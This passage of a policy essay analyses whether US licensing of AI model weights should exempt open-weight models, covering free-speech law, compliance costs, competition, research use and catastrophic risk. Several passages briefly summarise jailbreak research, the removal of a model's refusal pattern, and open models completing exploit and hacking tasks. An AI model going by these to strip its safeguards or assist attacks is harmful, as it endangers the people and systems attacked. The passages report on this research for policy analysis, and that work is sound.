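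The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in Bernstein's favour because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

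The best argument for treating weights as a machine part rather than speech is that programmers can read source code, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. The Bernstein panel also stressed that it was not ruling on all software. On the other side, scientists learn from weights by studying how a model represents facts or makes decisions, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. A recording on a disc is also unreadable without a machine, yet the First Amendment clearly protects it.

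Even if weights are speech, the government may regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that the code of a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to such rules, which means the government must show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

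This approach seems the most likely for weights. Preventing a mass-casualty attack is an important interest, so the dispute would be about whether the rule is too broad. A compute threshold is easy to defend as neutral about ideas, but it would cover harmless models. A test for dangerous capabilities would cover fewer of them, though a developer could argue that a test for biological knowledge restricts models based on the information they contain.

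### What a licence to publish would have to include

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

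The hydrogen bomb case is a closer match for a model that could help someone build a weapon. It supports a restraint when the danger is specific and very serious. It gives much less support to requiring approval for every model above a certain size, because under such a rule the government would not have to show that any particular model was dangerous.

When a law requires a licence for speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) sets the usual conditions. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. The Supreme Court said the censor must decide within a short, fixed period, go to court to defend a refusal and bear the burden of proof, and that the court must decide promptly. In a 1988 case about newspaper racks in Lakewood, Ohio, the Court rejected a permit system that gave the mayor unlimited discretion.

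If the MONITOR Act's licence had to meet these conditions, the regulator could not keep a developer waiting while evaluators asked for more tests. It would have to decide by a deadline, publish its standards and justify any refusal before a judge. An unexplained standard such as "acceptable risk" would be vulnerable to challenge, as would a test based on the applicant's reputation, like the one in the 2024 bill.

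The Court has been more lenient toward permits unrelated to the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it required clear standards for park event permits, but not *Freedman*'s special procedures. The government would argue that a licence for a powerful model resembles the park permit because it concerns what the model can do. A developer would argue that it resembles the film board's approval because officials inspect the work and decide whether the public may have it. The developer's comparison seems slightly better where the licence covers publication, but *Corley* gives the government a real chance.

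#### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act does not require a license for publication, but its emergency orders could stop it. Under the July House text, a provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and courts generally cannot review it until the Secretary issues a final order. If the developer requests a hearing the next day, the Secretary has 30 days to decide, so the developer could wait a month before a judge considers whether the model is dangerous.

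The bill has some of the safeguards that *Freedman* requires. The order is temporary, and the Secretary must prove the case at the hearing. But the Secretary's own department conducts the hearing, and the developer must then go to court to challenge the order. The judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, which is a difficult test to meet.

An exception lets developers bring claims earlier if they argue that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. It's unclear whether the exception also covers a claim that the section is valid but a particular order violates the developer's right to publish. Congress could solve much of this problem by letting a court review a provisional order within a few days, while the order stays in force.

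The transparency report raises a different constitutional issue because it requires developers to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate controversial content. A developer could cite that case to challenge a requirement to publish its views on catastrophic risk. A requirement to publish basic facts, such as a model's release date and languages, would be much less vulnerable to challenge.

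#### How an exemption would change the argument

Exempting open weights would remove the strongest free-speech claim against a licensing law. An open-weight developer publishes a file, while a closed developer that sells access through its servers mainly provides a service, though it could still argue that its models' answers are speech. The government could more easily defend a law that licensed only the service, even if the published file were just as dangerous.

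A narrower exemption for universities could create a new constitutional problem, because the Supreme Court distrusts laws that favour some speakers over others when the distinction reflects a preference about what they say. A company forbidden to publish weights that a university may publish would ask why the same file is dangerous on its website but safe on the university's. The government could answer that universities release models for a different purpose, but the purpose does not affect what a downloader can do with them. An exemption for controlled research, which keeps the weights inside the laboratory, is easier to justify because the risk is lower.

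### Whether academic research has stronger protection

The Supreme Court called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment" in *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), when it struck down New York rules meant to keep subversive teachers out of public universities. The case protects professors from political tests but does not give them a general right to conduct experiments without safety rules.

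Universities already need the government's permission for some dangerous research. For example, a laboratory must register with federal authorities to keep anthrax bacteria, and its staff must pass a security check. If training a powerful model is comparable, a development licence would be easier to defend than a licence to publish, because it regulates laboratory work. But training is a step toward publication, so a court might look more closely at a rule that made academic models impossible to produce.

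*Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000) is a discouraging precedent for professors seeking special treatment. Virginia required state employees, including professors, to get permission before viewing sexually explicit material on state computers, even for research. The Fourth Circuit upheld the law and said that any constitutional right to academic freedom belongs to the university, not to individual professors. But Virginia was acting as an employer, and Congress would have less freedom to restrict researchers who do not work for the federal government.

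Peter Junger, who brought the Sixth Circuit case, was a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for a course. The court's view of source code helped him, but it would have applied to anyone. So a university that publishes weights should expect much the same protection as a company that does.

Academics have a much stronger claim for the papers that accompany their models than for the models themselves. In Junger's case, the government allowed the export of a printed book chapter containing encryption code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. An AI licensing law could similarly let researchers describe how they trained a model and what they found, but require approval for the weights. Other scientists could then check the reasoning but would need money and chips to reproduce the model.

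## Whether exemptions preserve competition

The competition argument for exempting open-weight models has four steps:

1. Getting a model approved costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one.
2. The cost therefore takes a much bigger share of the small developer's budget.
3. Published weights let other companies build products without training a model of their own.
4. Exempting open release therefore keeps more competitors in the market.

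The first three steps of the argument are fairly sound. The last is weaker because most American rules already leave out small developers, and an exemption for open weights would also cover some of the world's richest companies.

### What approval would cost

No Western government has run a licensing system for general-purpose models, so the available estimates of compliance costs are for lighter duties. The most detailed comes from the think tank The Future Society, whose *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of meeting the requirements in the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. That draft required outside evaluation and covered open-source models too, so it was closer to an approval rule than the final Act is.

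| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €1,993 million |

A model with a hundred times the compute costs only about 70% more to check, which supports the first step of the argument.

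The Future Society called these costs negligible, at 1.34% of the investment in the smaller model and 0.07% in the larger one, and used the result to argue for stricter rules. But it assumed that every developer buys its own chips and spends €41 million a year on staff. It derived the staffing figure from OpenAI's accounts, and few small developers spend nearly that much.

A non-profit laboratory with an annual budget of €5 million is a more realistic case. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training at 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million. If costs rise in proportion to compute, the laboratory could train a model at 10^24 FLOP for about $1 million. Its compliance bill would be nearly as large as its computing bill. As a share of the whole budget, it compares with a large developer's as follows:

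Small laboratory: €824,000 / €5 million ≈ 16%

Large developer: €1.4 million / €1,993 million ≈ 0.07%

The small laboratory's share is more than 200 times as large. The Future Society deliberately estimated high, assuming San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation. If the internal team cost half as much, the bill would still be about 13% of the laboratory's budget.

The final AI Act requires much less of a model this size. It demands no risk evaluation or quality management system, and the open-source exemption mainly spares the developer from writing technical documentation. The European Commission once estimated that this documentation costs €20,000 to €30,000 for a high-risk system. That is about 0.5% of the laboratory's budget, though documenting a general-purpose model may cost more. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that complying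 with the Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, but that estimate is for whole systems rather than models.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it costs to comply with California's SB 53. The closest American figure is for a proposed federal rule that would have required AI developers to report to the Commerce Department. AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, gives the official estimate as 333 hours of work in the first year. It also got estimates from three chatbots, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but even 1,140 hours at an assumed $150 an hour would cost $171,000, less than 0.2% of a $100 million training run.

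None of these estimates includes the cost of waiting for a decision. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill gave officials 60 days to decide on a permit, and a laboratory with an annual budget of €5 million spends about €820,000 in that time. Staff could do other work while they wait, but a small developer with one product has less of it than Google does. A licence could therefore cost a small developer considerably more than the paperwork does.

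### Who makes the leading open models

The third step requires good open models to build on. There are plenty, and most of the popular ones are now Chinese.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

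Hugging Face (2026) gives a lower Chinese share for its whole site, where individuals and groups without a clear home country account for about half of all downloads.

| Measure | Date | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| All downloads, from Hugging Face | Year to spring 2026 | 41% |
| Downloads of leading language models, from Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| New derivative models, from Lambert and Brand | February 2026 | 70% |
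| Use of leading open models on OpenRouter, from Lambert and Brand | January 2026 | 73% |

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, so its figures measure use rather than downloads. Downloads are a rough guide to popularity because automated software may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company may download a large model once and run it for millions of customers. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Their data also grew out of a campaign for more American open models, whose supporters had a reason to highlight China's lead, though the other measures also show China ahead.

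Newer figures suggest that the lead has grown. Alibaba said in August 2026 that its models had been downloaded 3 billion times in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Alibaba's figure is far higher than any in Lambert and Brand's data, so it probably includes downloads of many more versions of each model.

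These figures do not show that exemptions keep open developers in business. Europe is the one place with a statutory exemption for open-source models, and its share of new derivative models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026. Most of that fall came before the Act's duties for models began in August 2025, so the exemption did not cause it, but it has not reversed it. China's success has more to do with strategy than with exemptions. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) describes a feedback loop in which open release and low prices bring in users, whose improvements attract more users.

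China's lead creates a problem for an American licence without an exemption. If the licence applied only to American developers, their customers could download Qwen instead. The licence would weaken American open developers without reducing the supply of open models. Applying it to foreign models too, as MacCarthy proposes, would treat American and foreign developers equally but leave American start-ups with fewer models to build on.

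### Prices and use

Open models are usually much cheaper to use than closed ones because any company with suitable servers can offer them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A closed model's owner decides who else can sell access to it.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared open and closed models using OpenRouter's records. Closed models cost about six times as much on average, yet they handled 80% of the tokens and brought in more than 95% of the revenue. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance on benchmarks and usually caught up within three to six months.

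Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers would save if they switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They put the saving across the whole market at $24.8 billion in 2025, although their methods gave anything from $20 billion to $48 billion. The estimate is best read as what customers pay for things that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, a trusted supplier and not having to rebuild their software. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and its records omit chatbot subscriptions and models that companies run on their own machines. Nagle works with the Linux Foundation, which campaigns for open models.

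Use has shifted a great deal since then. By late 2025, open-weight models had reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens, according to *State of AI* (2026). Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, an economist at Italy's central bank, followed the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on the same marketplace:

| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models of the four companies | Share |
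|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four companies lost most of their share in six months, while their own traffic nearly tripled. Open models did not gain all of that share, because other companies also sell closed models. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing a line of code, so the shift was probably slower among banks and hospitals with long contracts. Still, customers do switch, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which the share of open models changed with their price and ability relative to closed ones, as we would expect if the two compete.

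The price advantage is smaller for the strongest open models. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. In July 2026 Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 uses more tokens to reach an answer, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the abilities and prices of open models keep approaching those of frontier models, removing open models would cost customers less than the 2025 figures imply, but still a substantial amount.

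### The July 2026 letter

Nvidia's July letter on open weights, which Microsoft hosts, grew from 25 signatories to more than 270 by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

The letter's signatories argue that a start-up or university can adapt an open model instead of training one or paying frontier-model prices for every task. They also say that customers who hold the weights avoid depending on one supplier. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They do not explicitly ask for an exemption from safety testing, and a short test that every competent developer could pass might not count as a premature restriction.

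Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when more companies do. Microsoft and IBM sell cloud computing, and Dell sells servers. Hugging Face hosts model files, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that build on them, and Perplexity and Replit need models for their products. Mistral, Reflection and Arcee AI publish models themselves. The letter also defends distillation, which many smaller developers use to catch up.

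Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined after the launch, although they mostly sell closed models. Both also publish smaller open models. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, had not signed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", according to Fortune (2026).

The signatories' commercial interests do not make their argument wrong. Nvidia wants many companies to buy its chips, and competition authorities also want a market with many companies. But the developers of a small open-source project have different interests from the signatories. They would care much more about the cost of complying than about whether Meta can publish its largest model without a review.

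### Whether open weights shift power

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that openness does much for competition. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), they argue that publishing a model doesn't change who controls chips, data and distribution. A start-up with free weights still has to rent servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and reach customers who already use those companies' products.

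Taboga's evidence partly supports them. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the shares that fell most among the companies Taboga examined were those of two smaller Chinese laboratories that also published models. Zhipu's shares dropped 35% and MiniMax's 17% in two days, while Alibaba and Tencent, which have cloud services and hundreds of millions of customers, lost about 1%. Other news, including company earnings and the war with Iran, also affected shares that week, so Taboga does not claim that Kimi K3 caused the falls. But the pattern suggests that a free model hurts companies whose only product is a model.

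Moonshot met a related limit within days, when it paused new subscriptions because it lacked enough computing capacity. Meanwhile, Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Taboga compares this with the 1990s, when free software shifted profits from some vendors to companies that controlled infrastructure or customers. Amazon, for example, built a business on open database software that others had written.

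Widder, Whittaker and West's argument is less convincing about models themselves. Mistral led in open-model downloads in early 2024, then Meta, then Alibaba. Among the ten most popular models each month on OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later. Meta could not hold its lead despite its money and distribution. Smaller cloud companies, such as Together AI and Fireworks, also compete to host open models, a business that would hardly exist without open weights.

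Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the download study, expects both sides to be partly right. In the newsletter Interconnects, he predicts that a few companies will control the frontier, much as a few control cloud computing, while a large number of businesses share the revenue from open models. On that view, open weights support competition in ordinary uses of AI but do not threaten OpenAI or Anthropic at the frontier.

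How long the supply of open models will last is also uncertain. Artzi notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that, if claims of distillation are true, open models rely heavily on research that closed companies paid for. Chinese laboratories may also receive state support, though outsiders cannot tell how much. If either source of help disappeared, an exemption would not replace it.

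An exemption based on how a model is released could harm some small companies. A start-up that sells access to its own closed model would bear the cost of getting a licence, while Nvidia, which has far more money, could give away an equally capable model without one and profit from selling chips. Large companies are also better at securing exemptions. Slater notes that open-source developers won changes in California only because they had people with the legal and technical expertise to work with legislators, which many volunteer projects lack.

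### Whether size thresholds already protect small developers

A compute or revenue threshold spares small developers more directly than an exemption for open weights. The state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and they reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

Few developers come near the compute threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds* found fewer than ten developers above 1.5 × 10^25 operations in early 2025. That number has surely grown, but a training run of 10^26 operations still costs far more than most universities or start-ups can pay.

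Even some of the strongest open models may fall below it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. By the usual estimate, its main training run would reach the threshold only after this much text:

10^26 / (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

That is about ten times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The calculation shows that an efficient developer can build a leading open model without falling under an American compute-based rule. It does not prove that Kimi K3 is below the threshold, because it leaves out Moonshot's later training, in which the model practises tasks.

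An imaginary licence for releasing any model above 10^26 FLOP would affect different developers as follows:

| Developer | Needs a licence? | Effect of also exempting open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up fine-tuning someone else's open model | No | None directly |
| University publishing a model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP | No | None |
| Company publishing a model like Kimi K3, trained on 40 trillion tokens | No | None |
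| Start-up with $3 billion from investors, publishing a model above the threshold | Yes | No licence needed |
| Nvidia or Meta publishing a model above the threshold | Yes | No licence needed |
| Start-up selling access to a closed model above the threshold | Yes | None |

The exemption changes the outcome for two groups, well-funded start-ups and the largest companies. Well-funded start-ups matter for competition because they are trying to catch the leaders, but a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford an evaluation costing a million or two. For the largest companies, that cost is trivial.

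Thresholds do not always spare small developers. The White House review depends on how well a model can hack, so it could cover a small developer however little compute it used. The EU's duties begin at 10^23 FLOP, which is low enough to reach university projects. The open-source exemption does relieve small developers there, though the duties it lifts are fairly inexpensive to meet. Training also gets cheaper. If the price of 10^26 FLOP fell from $100 million to $10 million, many more start-ups would cross a threshold set at that level unless legislators raised it.

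Small companies also depend on models they could not train themselves. A threshold exempts the start-up in the table's first row from licensing, but the start-up would still suffer if licensing requirements led Meta or Nvidia to stop publishing large models. Exempting these large companies could therefore help small ones indirectly.

Whether exemptions preserve competition depends on whether a licence requirement would stop the largest AI companies from publishing their models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs to the developer. Companies therefore publish mainly for longer-term reasons, such as drawing other developers to their technology. A company that already accepts a short-term loss is unlikely to change its plans over a licensing bill equal to 0.07%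 of its investment.

If approval required a developer to monitor every user or be able to recall the model, as the Center for AI Policy's scoring criteria would have, even the richest company would have to keep its weights private. The competition argument for exemptions is strongest here, but it rests mainly on the unsuitable conditions rather than on fixed costs. Legislators could address it by changing those conditions or by exempting open models.

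An exemption may change what companies publish. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats the legal definition of "open-source" as an incentive for developers. A company facing an expensive licence could publish a model it had planned to sell, which would give small businesses more to build on. It could also publish just enough to qualify and withhold the data and methods a rival would need to compete.

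### What researchers would lose

Researchers use open models heavily. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific papers and found about 157,000 since January 2023 that used a language model in the research. Software separated actual use from passing mentions with about 89% accuracy. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the papers that relied on a single family of models used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87% used at least one open-weight family.

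Some of this work doesn't need the weights. A political scientist who uses Qwen to sort speeches by topic could probably use a closed model instead, at a higher price and with the risk that its owner later changes or withdraws it.

Some research requires a model's weights and cannot be done by sending questions to a company's server. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of odd-looking text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. They found the strings by calculating how each change to the text affected an open model's output, which requires access to the model's internal values. The same strings also worked on several closed chatbots, so the research exposed a fault in commercial products. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues traced refusals in 13 open chat models to a single pattern of internal activity. Removing the pattern stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made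 them refuse harmless requests.

If developers stopped publishing weights, scientists could still use the models they already had. They could study how a 2026 model represents facts, but they could not check whether their findings apply to newer ones. The loss would be small at first and grow each year. Universities could train replacements, as a Swiss team did with Apertus, but few have the computing power, and such models are much less capable than the ones companies sell.

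If American developers alone stopped releasing open models, researchers could turn to Chinese ones, which already make up about 60% of the open-weight choices in Dunivin's sample of papers that used a single model family. But researchers at Chinese institutions use these models far more than others do. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimated that 37% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model in 2026. Among papers with no visible link to China, 9% used a Chinese open model and nearly 19% used an open model from elsewhere. Scientists outside China would therefore have the most to lose if Meta, Google and Nvidia stopped releasing open models.

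An exemption for universities would free them from duties on their own models but would not make companies publish theirs, so researchers could still lose access to those models. Researchers could manage with an approval rule that delayed a new open model by a month, but a rule that open models could never satisfy would put their work at much greater risk.

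## Whether exemptions weaken controls on catastrophic risk

The case against exempting open-weight models is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of its licence or its developer's motives. Once weights are published, nobody can recall them or stop people from removing their safeguards. The last chance to stop a dangerous open model therefore comes just before publication, and an exemption removes the review at that point.

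The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how much risk an exemption adds in practice. The added risk is small if open models are too weak to be dangerous, if tests could not detect the danger, or if people could get the same capability elsewhere.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The most detailed public measurements concern hacking and come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got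 as far in this test as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Other estimates are similar. Barry based the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch AI found that open models have lagged closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

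The latest general estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By this measure the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so a single figure depends partly on its date.

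All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release. Companies often have the capability internally before then, so a government with early access gets more warning than the estimated lag.

#### From Claude Mythos Preview to a public download

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Open-weight models' lag of 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models implied that anyone would be able to download a comparable model between August and November.

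Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first, in July, and fell well short. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the following results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Browser flaws, out of 41, that the model exploited to run its own code | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

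Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-protected bank.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open model to match Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI did not compare Kimi with the April preview, but Mythos 5 is a later model in the same line. An ability that Anthropic had restricted in April was therefore probably available to everyone by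 early November, about seven months later.

Restricting a model therefore gives defenders some months to find and repair weaknesses, but it does not permanently stop hacking ability from spreading. The lag has broadly held since July, according to AISI, while the hacking ability of open models has risen. The White House review would not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the model has the kind of ability the review is meant to catch.

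### What tests before release can find

In 2025, OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the work. The researchers assumed that someone with money and skill would try to make the model dangerous, so they tried it first. They trained one version to do as well as possible on biological threat tasks, with access to web browsing, and another to do the same in hacking contests.

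Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in these fields. gpt-oss was slightly more capable in biology than existing open models but did not substantially advance what open models could do. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

Like the Apertus team's tests, the study shows that a developer can examine an open model in the form a criminal might use. Outside experts commented on the method, but OpenAI chose the tests, set the acceptable level of risk and made the decision. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel add in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models within weeks without publishing comparable tests.

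Compute thresholds would have missed gpt-oss too. OpenAI reported 2.1 million GPU-hours of training for the larger version. Even if every chip had run at its full theoretical speed of about 10^15 operations a second, the total would have been:

2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a tenth of the usual American one. So a law with the usual American threshold would have left the test voluntary even without an exemption for open weights.

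#### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A reviewer who finds a problem before release can ask the developer to fix it. The most promising fix so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

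The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the missing material, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The gap in the models' knowledge remained even after the team tried to teach them the material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier protections had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. They were also far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a larger model may infer more of what was missing from its training data.

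Moonshot later tried something similar for hacking. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, it removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
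| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by about a tenth, while the upgrade as a whole more than doubled it. Filtering probably works less well for hacking because a model that is very good at writing and repairing software already has most of the skills needed. Making a pathogen depends more on specialised facts that a developer can leave out.

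A law that exempts open-weight models makes this kind of filtering voluntary. Without the exemption, reviewers could require filtering where it works and determine how capable the model still is where it doesn't.

#### Safeguards and abilities

Current open models do not always refuse dangerous requests, even when nobody has tampered with them, which is another reason for a review to test what they can do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, although CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI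 caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release reply that a dangerous answer from an open model matters only if people could not already get it easily. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a method. An analyst first specifies the threat, then assesses how much of the risk exists without open models and how well current defences work against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

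They applied the method to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that the studies did too little to establish marginal risk. In their own analysis, they judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders could use the same models. They were more worried about fake sexual images of real people. The NTIA used much the same reasoning in 2024 when it recommended monitoring instead of restrictions.

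#### Hacking

The low estimate for hacking was reasonable in early 2024 but is hard to defend now. Before AI, an attack like "The Last Ones" took an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, an open model, completed it once in ten tries, and a stronger open model has since been released. Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

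Open models add risk even though attackers can also misuse closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can interrupt an attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had run an open model on its own servers, the model's developer could not have seen the activity, cut off access or warned the victims.

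Defenders benefit from open models too. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. The benefit is real for organisations that cannot send confidential code to an outside company, but smaller for the many others that can already pay for a stronger closed model. Open models also give attackers help that closed developers try to deny them.

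#### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to some of those needed to make a virus. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the trial was too small to tell whether this was due to chance.

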